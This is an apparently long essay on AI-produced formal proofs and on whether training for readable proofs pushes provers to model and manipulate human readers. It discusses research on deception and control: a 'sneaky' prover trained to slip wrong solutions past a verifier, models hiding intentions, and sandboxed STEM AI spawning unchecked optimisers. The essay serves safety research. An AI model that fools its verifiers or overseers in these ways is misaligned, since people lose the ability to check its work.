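The Riemann hypothesis had been open since 1859. Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved it with Anthropic's model Claude and released the proof as code. A day later, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in it. They had applied four tests that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a prominent Lean user, had published the week before:

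1. The formal statement must be correct. This one was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it.
2. The code must compile. Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code must prove that exact statement. Two separate tools compared them.
4. The proof must not exploit a flaw in Lean. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

Programs can carry out the last three tests. The first requires human judgement, and it was unusually easy here. Mathlib's statement amounts to

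$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\neq -2,-4,-6,\dots,\quad s\neq 1\ \Longrightarrow\ \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12.$$

In words, every zero of the zeta function $\zeta$ has real part one half, apart from some well-known exceptions. The condition $s\neq1$ is included because the zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must return a value for every input.

The definition of $\zeta$ matters just as much. Textbooks often introduce it as the infinite sum $1+1/2^s+1/3^s+\dots$, which converges only when the real part of $s$ is large enough. Lean usually assigns the value 0 to a sum that doesn't converge, so this definition would give the function spurious zeros and make the hypothesis trivially false. Mathlib uses the correct definition, which mathematicians wrote before Alpöge's proof existed, so neither he nor Claude could have adapted it to suit the proof.

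Even with the certificate, Alpöge lacked a full explanation. He wrote that he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them might make no sense. Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that one doesn't fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, who had not claimed to understand everything. Calegari thought work on the hypothesis could now begin.

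On the same day, another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, released an incomplete proof of about 900 pages, developed without AI over almost 12 years. According to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, considers it credible and without major gaps. The Lean proof makes Masullo's almost redundant if the goal is to know whether the hypothesis is true. But nearly all mathematicians already believed it was, and many published theorems assume it. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, said that people had really wanted to know why it was true. Masullo's draft could be more useful for that than the 17 million lines of the Lean proof, because people can read it, even with its gaps.

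### Do mathematicians agree about what proofs are for?

Tao (2026) published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* shortly after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement. In it, he and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, make Thurston's argument about AI. They describe solving problems as a tool and a proxy for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because nobody could do it without new ideas, which other people then studied, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. AI companies can now produce the solution without the rest of that process. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who also signed the declaration, compares this to being dropped by air on the summit of Everest.

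Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, declined to sign the letter. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees that people learn a great deal by working on problems. But he thinks mathematicians range from those who want understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems to those who want to solve problems mainly because it helps them understand. He places himself closer to the first group and doesn't want to call either temperament wrong.

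Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, raises a different objection in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that standards of proof and understanding have always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, already runs to thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. Mathematicians may similarly have to work in groups to interpret what AI systems produce.

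This comparison helps Nguyen less than it seems to, because different people understood different parts of the classification when they wrote it, and a newcomer could ask them. When an AI system writes a proof, there may at first be nobody to ask, although a chatbot might be able to explain some of it. The declaration's historical claim is also too simple. The colouring of Pythagorean triples shows that, well before language models could solve open problems, people could solve them without gaining much insight.

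### Rewriting machine proofs for people

Formal proofs can also help people understand why an argument works. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, asked Lean users to check a theorem of his because he still had some doubts about the proof. Lean (2026) recounts that a team led by Johan Commelin verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Scholze said afterwards that he had learned from the project what made his argument work.

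Machine-written proofs are usually messier. Alpöge admitted that his code was full of "garbage". Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that one team had cut the code to about 76,000 lines by the end of November. At 40 lines per page, that is 1,900 pages instead of 425,000. The shorter version is still far from an explanation, but it is short enough for people to start looking for one.

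Work on smaller problems has gone further. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro and the prover Aristotle produced a Lean proof for Erdős problem 728, which concerns when one product of factorials divides another. Erdős's wording allowed trivial answers, so people first had to work out what he meant. Nat Sothanaphan then translated the Lean proof into ordinary mathematics. His version shows that the argument takes one prime at a time and counts the carries when adding numbers written in base that prime. A number theorist can recognise this as a standard method and consider where else it might work.

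People can also start with a proof and use an AI to formalize it. Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon had a disproof of another Erdős conjecture, which carried a $1,000 prize, and used ChatGPT to write it in Lean. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, cites this case in his slides and says that without the verifier, "an AI said so" is not mathematics. The Martians in Tymoczko's example had no such verifier to check Simon's claims.

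Buzzard has moved towards using Lean to decide which AI proofs deserve attention. In an account on skybrian, he describes how Alexeev of OpenAI got ChatGPT to formalise a counterexample to an Erdős conjecture in June 2026. Buzzard called some of the code horrible, but it contained a proof. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he also compiled a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Claude agents had written in 11 days, but said that the result taught us nothing about mathematics. People had understood the theorem's proof since the 1990s, and the new version was for a machine.

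Unlike a proof for a machine, a proof for people has to suit its particular readers. Sothanaphan could refer number theorists to the theorem about carries by name, but a first-year student would need a statement of it, an example and probably a proof. Legibility, meaning how easily a person can follow an output and see why it is correct, therefore depends on what the reader already knows.

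## Does training for readable proofs require a model of the reader?

If a prover's only reward comes from a proof checker, knowing about its readers doesn't improve its score. If developers also reward it for proofs that people find clear, it will score better by learning what readers already understand, where they get lost and what they skim over. Training for readable proofs could therefore create pressure to model humans in a domain that otherwise has very little of it. The strength of that pressure depends on how the developers measure clarity.

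### Feedback on results and feedback on reasoning

In their 2021 discussion, Shah and Garrabrant distinguished feedback on a system's results from feedback on how it reached them. Feedback on results can be fairly independent of people. For example, a test of whether a simulated bridge stands up contains almost no information about the engineers who run it. Shah thought feedback on reasoning would necessarily contain a lot of information about people, because there seems to be no good way to judge reasoning independently of humans. The system would then pick up some of that information. Garrabrant tentatively agreed.

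Shah guessed that adding feedback on reasoning to a system built to do physics would increase its information about humans roughly tenfold, though he said he had made the number up. For a system that does sales or marketing, he guessed an increase of about 1 per cent, because the task already requires so much knowledge of people. The contrast is more useful than the figures, because it suggests that a prover that starts with almost no information about people would have the largest relative increase, although the total may still be very small.

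Formal mathematics is a partial exception to Shah's claim. Lean gives feedback on reasoning without any human judgement, but only on whether each step is valid. It doesn't check what makes a proof readable, which is whether each step is worth spelling out, whether lemmas have helpful names and whether the main idea comes early enough.

### Asking people which proofs are clear

The most direct method is to have mathematicians rate proofs for clarity and reward the prover for high ratings. This requires the most extensive model of humans, because the prover has to learn which steps its raters want explained and which they find tedious. It may also learn that they rarely question a step introduced with "clearly", or that they give higher ratings to a proof that resembles one they already know.

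If Lean has checked the proof, these habits can't lead the raters to accept a false theorem, but they can still lead them to think they understand a proof when they don't. Raters will often give an explanation that only feels clear the same rating as one that teaches the reader something, so the prover gets the same reward for both.

Developers could try to correct for raters' mistakes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modelling what human evaluators believe about an AI's behaviour to interpret their feedback better. If a rater praised a proof because she wrongly assumed that it covered every case, the training procedure could discount her praise. This might make the ratings more accurate, but it requires an explicit model of where people go wrong. Developers could use that model as a safeguard, but a prover that acquired the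 same information could predict which gaps its readers tend to miss.

### Convincing a weaker model

Another method replaces the human reader with a small language model. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, by Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI, tested it on grade-school maths problems with known answers. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions in ordinary language, so Lean could not check them. A smaller model, the verifier, learned to judge whether they were correct. Unlike a proof checker, it can be wrong.

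The prover plays two roles. In the helpful role, it tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts. In the sneaky role, it tries to write incorrect ones that the verifier also accepts. Each round of training has two stages:

1. The verifier trains on a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions from earlier rounds, and learns to give the correct ones higher scores.
2. The prover trains by reinforcement learning against the new verifier, playing each role half the time.

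A solution's reward depends on $V'$, the verifier's score for it minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role:

$$R=\begin{cases} c\,h\,V' & \text{if } V'>0,\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is +1 for a correct solution and −1 for an incorrect one, and $h$ is +1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role. Suppose a correct solution scores 2 points above average and an incorrect one scores 1 point above. In the helpful role, the reward is 2 for the correct solution and −1 for the incorrect one. In the sneaky role, the rewards are −2 and 1. Any solution that scores below average gets a reward of −1, even if it is correct, so the prover gains nothing from a correct solution that the verifier can't follow.

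The training aims for two properties taken from the theory of interactive proofs, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that no prover of the same kind can get the verifier to accept an incorrect solution. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the game has a stable outcome exactly when both properties hold, but their proof assumes provers that can produce any solution, which real networks can only approximate.

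The researchers tested whether the method helped people by giving human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. They first tested a prover trained only to get the right answer. It solved many more problems than the original model, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. The contractors judged them less accurately and more slowly than the original model's solutions. With the game, the contractors' accuracy on the helpful prover's solutions rose from round to round and their checking time fell. By the end, they could check the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's, and the helpful prover solved substantially more problems.

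In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report that a prover trained to write readable proofs solved 60 per cent of problems, while one trained only for correctness solved 80 per cent. Researchers call this loss a legibility tax.

### How much of a human model does the game need?

The benefit carried over to people, which is surprising, as Kirchner and colleagues note, because no person rated the solutions for clarity during training. But both models had learned from human text and had some extra training on mathematics that included human-written proofs. The final prover was only about as legible as the model it started from. Most of its legibility therefore seems to have come from human writing, and the game kept it from declining as accuracy improved.

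Kirchner and colleagues also ran the game starting from a model without the extra mathematical training and got similar results, but that model had still learned from general text. A stricter test would use two networks that had never seen human language, such as a strong and a weak version of Minimo, the prover that sets its own problems. If people found the resulting proofs easier to follow, it would mean that proofs suited to a weak network tend to suit human readers too. I expect the benefit would be smaller, because what a network finds easy depends on what it has learned.

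The prover also has to model the verifier. The game worked when the verifier used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's pretraining compute. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions became hard to read and the verifier stopped becoming more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the sneaky prover could predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself, but they can't rule out badly chosen settings as the cause.

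As training went on, the sneaky prover's errors became subtler and the contractors became worse at spotting them, though Kirchner and colleagues say this comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The helpful and sneaky provers are the same network, with an instruction that tells it which role to play. In the formula, they differ only in the sign of $h$. In their case against human models, Kumar and Garrabrant worried that a small bug could turn a system that models people into one that manipulates them. Here the developers built both behaviours into one system on purpose. They could discard the sneaky role after training, but the network would keep what it had learned about fooling a limited reader.

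Another limitation of the game, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), is that it optimises for legible reasoning rather than true conclusions. Kirchner and colleagues' experiment used known answers to steer the helpful prover towards correct solutions. Research problems don't come with answers, although a checked formal proof could supply one.

A verifier need not resemble a reader. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes Self-Proving Models, in which a trained model must convince a fixed, handwritten checking program. This training rewards neither knowledge of readers nor proofs that people can follow.

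### Making formal proofs shorter

A third approach measures clarity with a number that a program can compute, usually the proof's length. By this measure, machine-written proofs have plenty of room for improvement. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) cites a Lean proof of a 2025 IMO problem that ran to 4,357 lines, 16 times as long as the same proof in ordinary language.

The system first removes commands that do nothing. A language model with 7 billion parameters then suggests shorter versions, Lean rejects the invalid ones, and the process repeats from the shortest valid proof. The model learned from its own successful attempts, without human examples of simplified proofs. In one version of the training, its reward was the fraction of the proof it removed.

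| Proofs | Average reduction in length |
|---|---|
| MiniF2F (Olympiad and undergraduate problems) | 87% |
| PutnamBench (undergraduate competition problems) | 57% |
| Four problems from the 2025 IMO | 49% |

Longer proofs shrank less. The 4,357-line proof went from 36,478 tokens to 20,506, which is still far too long for most people to read.

Counting tokens requires no knowledge of readers, so this method creates no pressure to model them. The cost is that the shortest proof isn't always the clearest. One MiniF2F problem gives three equations and asks for a proof that $abc=-56$:

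$$3a+b+c=-3,\qquad a+3b+c=9,\qquad a+b+3c=19.$$

The original Lean proof has 214 tokens. It subtracts equations to get $b=a+6$ and $c=a+11$, finds that $a=-4$, $b=2$ and $c=7$, and multiplies. ProofOptimizer's version has 11 tokens. It states that $a=-4$ and leaves the rest to automatic tactics, so it never shows the reader the values of $b$ and $c$.

A good teacher would probably add the three equations instead, which gives $5(a+b+c)=25$, so $a+b+c=5$. Subtracting this from each equation gives $2a=-8$, $2b=4$ and $2c=14$. This proof is longer than 11 tokens, but it uses the symmetry of the problem and a student could reuse the idea.

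Short proofs can also be slow to check. Gu and colleagues found that a brief command to try every case sometimes replaced a quicker argument, and they avoided this by minimising checking time instead of length. Length and checking time are useful targets that don't involve a reader, as are the similar ones that later tools have added. *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (2026) aims for proofs that are shorter, take less computation to check and are compatible with several versions of Lean.

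### Reorganising proofs instead of shrinking them

In *Proof-Refactor*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that length is a poor measure of readability because it rewards compression over meaningful lemmas. Their system uses language models to pick out parts of a proof, turn them into general lemmas, prove those lemmas and rebuild the original proof using them.

One of their examples is a 1968 Putnam problem. It asks for a proof that, for any sequence $K_0, K_1, K_2, \dots$ of compact sets of rational numbers, some compact set of rationals is not contained in any $K_n$. (A set of real numbers is compact if it is bounded and contains all its limit points.) The idea is to choose, for each $n$, a rational number $q_n$ within $1/(n+1)$ of 0 but outside $K_n$. The set consisting of 0 and all the $q_n$ is compact, but no $K_n$ contains it.

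In the machine-written proof, this idea was hard to find inside a long argument for why the new set is compact. A rival system, Claude Code with instructions for refactoring, moved that argument into a separate lemma but left it almost unchanged. Proof-Refactor replaced it with two general facts: any non-empty open set of rationals contains a point outside any given compact set, and a sequence converges to a point if its $n$th term is always within $1/(n+1)$ of that point. The proof shrank from 86 lines to 52, and its structure became visible.

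On 12 proofs from the 2025 Putnam Competition, Proof-Refactor had a higher average score than its rival for human readability (4.26 against 3.99) but shortened the proofs less, cutting the number of words by an average of 4.5 per cent against 8.3. On 96 proofs from PutnamBench, it did better on both measures.

A language model scored the proofs for readability using a written marking scheme. People applied the same scheme to 28 problems, and the model's choice of the better version matched theirs in 75 per cent of cases. Random guessing would match about half the time, so the model's ratings reflect some of what human readers see, but they would be an unreliable target for training. Fu and colleagues used the model only to compare finished proofs. A prover trained on its ratings would start to learn human tastes.

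An AI can follow written conventions with much less information about people. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) includes the instructions for an AI agent that tidies Lean code to suit Mathlib. The agent must, for example, state lemmas as generally as possible and write a series of equations as a chain. *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) advises choosing the tactic that does exactly what its plain-language description suggests, since people read Lean code too. In one case, it replaces a roundabout way of rewriting an assumption with the ordinary rewriting command.

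Rules like these record what Lean users have learned about how other users read proofs. A page of them is a very small model of humans, and a program could enforce some of them without a language model. Enforcing them would make proofs more orderly, but no general rule can identify the one surprising step in a particular proof.

### A prover and a separate explainer

Developers could also divide the work between two systems. A prover without a model of humans would find a formal proof, and a language model would explain it. Kirchner and colleagues suggest a similar division for language models, with one model trained for accuracy and another trained to turn its working into a clear justification. They think this might reduce or remove the legibility tax.

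Kim and Lee tested the idea on grade-school maths. They trained a solver solely to get correct answers, then trained a separate translator to rewrite its solutions for a small verifier without changing the answers.

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with separate translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

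The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time, so separating the jobs almost eliminated the loss of accuracy. The comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage, because the prover in the ordinary game had no space to reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee acknowledge this as another possible cause of its low score. They did not test the translator's solutions on people, but they observed that the solutions became shorter and better structured.

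A formal prover would help with two weaknesses in Kim and Lee's experiment. The solver was wrong on 43 per cent of problems, and a translator that keeps a wrong answer has to argue for something false. Lean would reject a false proof before it reached the explainer. Kim and Lee also counted a translation as faithful if its final answer matched, even if the reasoning was completely different. With a formal proof, a program could also compare the reasoning by translating each claim in the explanation into Lean and checking that it follows from the proof's lemmas, though the translation might contain errors.

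Such a program could not judge what the explainer emphasises or leaves out. If a formal proof has 1,000 lemmas and the explanation has room for 20, there are about $3\times10^{41}$ ways to choose them, and an explainer could describe any of these selections accurately. It might write a page about an elegant lemma and one sentence about the 400 cases that establish most of the result. Or it might explain the faulty version of the twin prime conjecture without mentioning that Lean's subtraction stops at zero. Each sentence would match the formal proof, but the reader would wrongly believe that someone had proved the twin prime conjecture.

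Choosing well requires a model of the reader, so this arrangement still includes one, but only in a system that doesn't find the proofs. This separation lasts only while information flows one way. If developers retrained the prover on readers' reactions to the explanations, or kept whichever prover led to the most popular explanations, information about readers would reach the prover too.

### Which checks stay independent?

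Each way of making proofs readable gives up a different amount of the independence that makes a human audit worth having.

| Method | Where knowledge of readers enters | What readers' approval is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for length | Nowhere | Good evidence of clarity |
| Written conventions | A few rules that people wrote | Good evidence on anything the rules don't cover |
| Prover–verifier game | The prover, through a verifier that learned from human text | Weaker evidence, since the prover practised persuading a similar reader |
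| Human ratings | The prover | Weak evidence, since the prover trained to win approval |
| Separate explainer | The explainer | Good evidence about the prover's work, weaker about the explanation |

For formal proofs, Lean's check that the theorem follows is equally reliable in every row, unless the prover has found a flaw in the checker. But people get worse at judging whether they have understood the proof and whether the formal statement is the one they wanted.

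Developers could make training depend less on readers' approval by testing what readers can do with an explanation, as the AlphaZero researchers did when they gave grandmasters new puzzles. A mathematician who has understood a proof should be able to adapt it to a related problem or notice when someone has removed a necessary assumption. Training an explainer on such tests would still reward it for modelling its readers, but mainly for modelling how they learn, and flattery would earn very little reward.

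### Is illegible reasoning the greater danger?

A serious objection to keeping people's judgement out of training is that a system learning only from results may come to reason in ways nobody can follow. Its overseers may then fail to notice when something goes wrong. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, rewarding only correct answers quickly made solutions to grade-school problems unintelligible.

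Garrabrant thought this risk differed in kind from the risk of human modelling. He didn't claim to know which was worse, and wanted researchers to study both. Shah was more optimistic that overseers could catch manipulation, so he saw less reason to avoid feedback on reasoning. By the end of the discussion he was slightly more interested in systems without human models, because such feedback might introduce unnecessary risks. He still wouldn't have put resources into them.

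Readable proofs answer the objection less well than they appear to, because people can follow a proof without knowing how the prover found it. Kirchner and colleagues also distinguish a legible solution, which lets a reader check the answer, from an explanation of how the model actually reasoned. A prover could write readable proofs even if its internal reasoning were completely unlike a person's.

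Kirchner and colleagues warn that rewarding a model's reasoning for looking clear may encourage the model to hide its intentions. They see an advantage in using a separate translator, which can leave the original reasoning as it is. Overseers could then inspect that reasoning, even if they found it hard to read.

The separate explainer also fits Garrabrant's hope that overseers could detect whether a system was thinking about people at all. That test would not be useful on a prover trained to please readers, because the prover would have to think about them. If only the explainer thinks about readers, overseers could still test the prover, which is likely to be the more capable of the two at mathematics.

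## Can work in formal domains be useful without models of humans?

A prover can work without a model of its readers if a separate system writes the explanations. This separation is only worthwhile if the prover does something people need. The last step in the argument from self-play is the assumption that it can, because what is true of Go and Lean proofs should also be true of formal domains with practical value. STEM AI, one of the 11 proposals for safe advanced AI that Hubinger compared in 2020, depends on a similar assumption.

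### Training only on science and mathematics

Under this proposal, developers train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics. They use transparency tools, which partly reveal what a network is computing, to check that the model reasons only about its sandbox, the closed set of problems it works on. Hubinger expects that a model without detailed knowledge of people would be much less able to trick them.

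Hubinger assesses the safety of each proposal in two parts. One part, outer alignment, is whether people would like a model that actually pursued its training objective. He thinks STEM AI probably fails this test in the limit, because the best possible solver of science problems would have instrumental goals that put it in conflict with people.

Inner alignment concerns whether training produces a model that pursues the intended objective. The sandbox should help, since a model that never considers the outside world can't plan against anyone in it. But Hubinger points out that such a model could create other models that do. For example, a model working on molecular simulation might write a learning program as part of its answer, and the developers' checks on the first model would not cover the second.

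He sees two possible remedies. Developers could prevent the model from doing any optimisation of its own, or ensure that it evaluates its outputs by a fixed standard, without regard to their later consequences. He thinks either would be easier without models of humans, because a model that represents agents such as people is more likely to become agent-like itself.

Hubinger also considers whether a leading developer could train such a system without losing its lead. In 2020 he left this open, because it depended on how hard science problems would be for machine learning compared with language. In mathematics, the evidence since then has favoured training on language, because the provers that handle the widest range of problems all learned from human text.

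A model that only does science can't do most of the jobs people want from AI, but Hubinger thinks its advances in areas such as protein folding or nanotechnology could be worth more than anything other kinds of advanced AI would produce. However, STEM AI is the only one of the 11 proposals that can't help researchers align later AI systems, because its safety depends on not modeling humans. It could even make the situation worse by providing technology that makes powerful AI easier to build without making it safer.

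### AlphaFold

In the 2021 discussion, Garrabrant said he wanted to know whether an AI could do superhuman scientific work without humans. Shah thought it almost certainly could, and gave AlphaFold as an example.

DeepMind's AlphaFold program predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, and its shape largely determines what it does. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes about as accurately as experiments measure them, in a blind test on proteins whose structures were still unpublished.

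AlphaFold learned from laboratory data rather than through self-play. It trained on about 170,000 protein structures measured over roughly half a century, and it used large databases of protein sequences from many species. The sequences contain clues about shape. If the amino acids at positions 20 and 85 tend to change together across a family of related proteins, the two positions probably touch in the folded protein, so a change at one favours a matching change at the other. AlphaFold also trained on its own most confident predictions for about 350,000 more sequences, which was the closest its training came to self-play.

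Although people collected these structures, the data describe molecules, not human thoughts or preferences. If biologists had studied different proteins, the archive would have different entries, but haemoglobin would still have the same shape. The choice of entries carries a little information about people, such as which diseases they study and which proteins they find easy to crystallise. That information would not help AlphaFold predict a fold, so training did not reward using it.

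AlphaFold is good evidence that an AI can do useful, superhuman work without a model of humans. It is much weaker evidence for the argument from self-play, because protein structure isn't a formal domain. No program can quickly check whether a predicted shape is right, so AlphaFold had to learn from structures determined over decades of laboratory work. Developers can't use the same method in a field that has no such archive.

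### How much must a useful system know about what people want?

Kumar and Garrabrant question their own approach in *Thoughts on Human Models* because it isn't obvious how a system that has mastered theorem proving or atom-by-atom manufacturing would lead to a good future. Giving people access to a superintelligent system that contains nothing about their values doesn't ensure that the future reflects those values. Somebody would also have to restate each useful task as an exact objective that doesn't involve people, and exact objectives often leave out things people care about.

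Shah raised a related objection in a 2019 comment on the essay. Of all the ways an AI could behave, people want only a few. Each bit of information about what they want halves the number of candidates, so 20 bits would reduce a million to about one. A general preference for plans with few side effects provides only a few bits. Shah argued that the most useful systems will be those that obtain the most bits and interpret them correctly. But such a system would understand people very well, even if nobody set out to give it a human model. Developers who avoid human models must therefore accept fewer bits and a less useful system. Shah compared Siri, Apple's assistant at the time, with Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*.

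This is convincing for an assistant, but what the bits are about matters more than how many there are. There are 20 common amino acids, so specifying a protein with 300 of them takes up to $300\log_2 20$, or about 1,300 bits. All of these bits describe what the user wants, which is the shape of this particular protein, but they contain almost no information about how the user thinks. The same is true of a theorem written in Lean. Shah's argument is strongest when people can't write down what they want, as with a pleasant city, and much weaker when a short, exact description is enough.

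Shah allowed for narrow tools with formal specifications, but expected a limit to how useful they could be. He thought developers could accept lower performance only if countries coordinated very closely or one developer was far ahead of the rest. Even then, people would have to make the overall plan themselves, because a system that can't predict how society will respond can't plan for that response.

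### Is it worth trying at long odds?

In 2021, Garrabrant argued that an AI could do powerful scientific work without models of humans, that this would be substantially safer, and that scientific work alone might be enough to save the world. Shah was slightly more pessimistic about each claim, and neither expected the whole plan to succeed.

Shah accepted that AI could do some science this way but thought it probably couldn't learn scientific reasoning in general. AlphaFold is built to answer one kind of question, while a scientist also has to decide which questions are worth asking and what to try when a method fails. Shah thought that a system could learn this from scratch only through something like evolution, and that learning it from people would be far easier.

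Garrabrant replied that designers could build in ideas about good decision-making without passing on much information about people. He doubted that examples of how people make decisions would be much more useful than people's theories of how they should make them. Shah disagreed, but not confidently. The comparison between provers gives Shah's view some support, though the provers had very unequal computing budgets.

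Garrabrant thought the approach deserved a lot of attention even at modest odds. If, for example, each of his three claims has a one in five chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is 0.8 per cent. Someone who gives the usual approaches a 50 per cent chance of success would see this one as a distraction, but someone who gives them 1 per cent would want researchers to work on both. Garrabrant said he had no plan he thought likely to work, whereas Shah thought learning from people was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed as avoiding human models. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how likely the alternatives were to work, which results from Go or mathematics can't settle.

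Garrabrant also found it hard to say what such a system should be used for. When another participant asked for a plausible example, he said he couldn't give a good story based on physics as it is. His best suggestion was technology for scanning brains, so that people could be run as software and work on AI safety much faster. Hobson described the same task without mentioning minds, as extracting the maximum information from an arbitrary sample of biological molecules. Hubinger also suggests directing STEM AI towards brain emulation, though he is unsure how much this would help.

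Researchers can test a scanner's resolution on a piece of tissue without modelling a person. But to find out whether a scan has captured a particular person, they would have to compare the copy's behaviour with the original's, and rewarding a system for passing this test would give it a strong incentive to model that person.

### Three tasks compared

Theorem proving, protein structure and transit design involve people to different degrees.

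| | Proving a stated theorem | Predicting a protein's structure | Designing a city's transit system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the success test? | A person writes the statement, and a proof checker does the rest | Nobody, since a laboratory measures the structure | Planners, who have to decide what makes a system good |
| Does the result depend on human behaviour? | No | No | Yes, on when, where and how people choose to travel |
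| Who applies the answer? | Mathematicians and engineers | Biologists and drug developers | The city and its passengers |

People choose which theorem to prove and then use the result. Suppose engineers rely on a proof that a messaging system reveals nothing to anyone without the password. If users choose their dogs' names as passwords, the proof remains valid, but their messages are no longer safe. Someone has to know that users do this, but it can be the engineers, after the proof is finished, so building this knowledge into the prover would not help.

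Protein structure is similar, but the path to a useful result is longer. A drug developer might use a predicted shape to design a molecule that blocks the protein. This requires knowledge of human bodies, which is different from knowing how people think. If the drug is a painkiller, its success in trials depends partly on how much pain patients report. Predicting which patients tend to report an improvement whatever they take would help an AI that ran the whole process and was rewarded for successful trials, but not one that only predicts shapes.

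In transit design, the best solution depends partly on what passengers prefer. Suppose a city can afford one of two lines. The express takes 20 minutes and runs every 20 minutes, so passengers wait 10 minutes on average. The slower line takes 28 minutes and runs every 5, for an average wait of 2.5. If the goal is to minimise total time, the express is better, at 30 minutes against 30.5. But if passengers dislike a minute of waiting as much as two minutes on the train, the slower line is better, because its trip is equivalent to 33 minutes on the train and the express trip to 40.

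Planners could put that factor of two into the objective themselves, which would give the system only one fact about people. But passengers also respond to what the city builds. Some will give up their cars if trains are frequent, and some will move house. To account for this, the planners might test each design against a program that simulates travellers. This program is in effect a verifier that contains mistakes about people. A design system trained against it will do better by learning how the simulated travellers choose, and it will also find the designs whose popularity the simulation exaggerates.

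Parts of the project still fit a formal domain. A program can check whether a timetable ever puts two trains at the same platform at once, or whether a bridge design meets a load standard. Planners could give these parts to a system without human models and make the choices about passengers themselves. This division keeps the engineers' audit of the bridge independent, but it is slower than letting one system do everything, so a city or company in a hurry may not accept it.

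### Learning from experience instead of human data

Silver, the lead author of the AlphaGo Zero paper, also thinks that success in games is not enough. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, acknowledge that agents like AlphaZero never moved from simulations with one exact reward to open-ended problems with many vague ones. Language models handle a much wider range of tasks, but Silver and Sutton argue that learning from people limits these models to what people already know. They want agents to learn mainly from their own experience of the world, over months or years.

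Their agents would receive grounded rewards, which measure the consequences of an action. For example, a report from someone who ate a cake is a grounded reward, while an expert's rating of the recipe is an opinion formed before anyone has tasted the cake. An agent designing materials could learn from measurements of their strength, and one trying to reduce global warming could learn from carbon dioxide levels.

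Learning from experience removes much of the human data but not the reason to model humans. Silver and Sutton's list of possible signals includes measurements of a material's strength, which contain no information about anyone's judgement, but it also includes sales, likes, income and exam results, which all depend on what people do. In one example, a health assistant predicts how its advice will affect a user's heart rate and sleep, and what the user will say later. Such an assistant could start with no human data and end up with a detailed model of one person. Silver and Sutton note that a dog learns entirely from experience and that people are part of that experience, so experience and human data aren't opposites.

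Silver and Sutton also rely on human models for safety. A user would set a broad goal, such as getting fitter, and a network would turn this into a reward based on measurements such as sleep and steps taken. The user's satisfaction would then adjust the reward, so a small amount of human feedback could direct a great deal of independent learning. An agent that noticed people becoming worried or distressed could change its behaviour. Silver and Sutton don't claim this guarantees alignment, and they accept that such agents may be harder to interpret and give people fewer chances to intervene.

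This arrangement would raise Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about manipulation. An agent rewarded when its users are satisfied can fix what they complain about, or it can learn what stops them from complaining. Grounding protects against this only when the agent can't easily change the measurement by influencing a person. For example, an agent might persuade a patient to report less pain, but it can't use persuasion to lower the reading on a carbon dioxide sensor.

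### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver has since left DeepMind to pursue this approach at his own company in London, Ineffable Intelligence. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* quotes the company's aim of building an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". According to Physics World, Silver told an audience in Heidelberg that giving an AI existing human knowledge doesn't answer the deepest question of how it can learn to solve problems for itself. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Sequoia promises a system with no pretraining and no imitation. This is an ambition, and Sequoia is an investor, so its promise isn't independent evidence of what the company can do.

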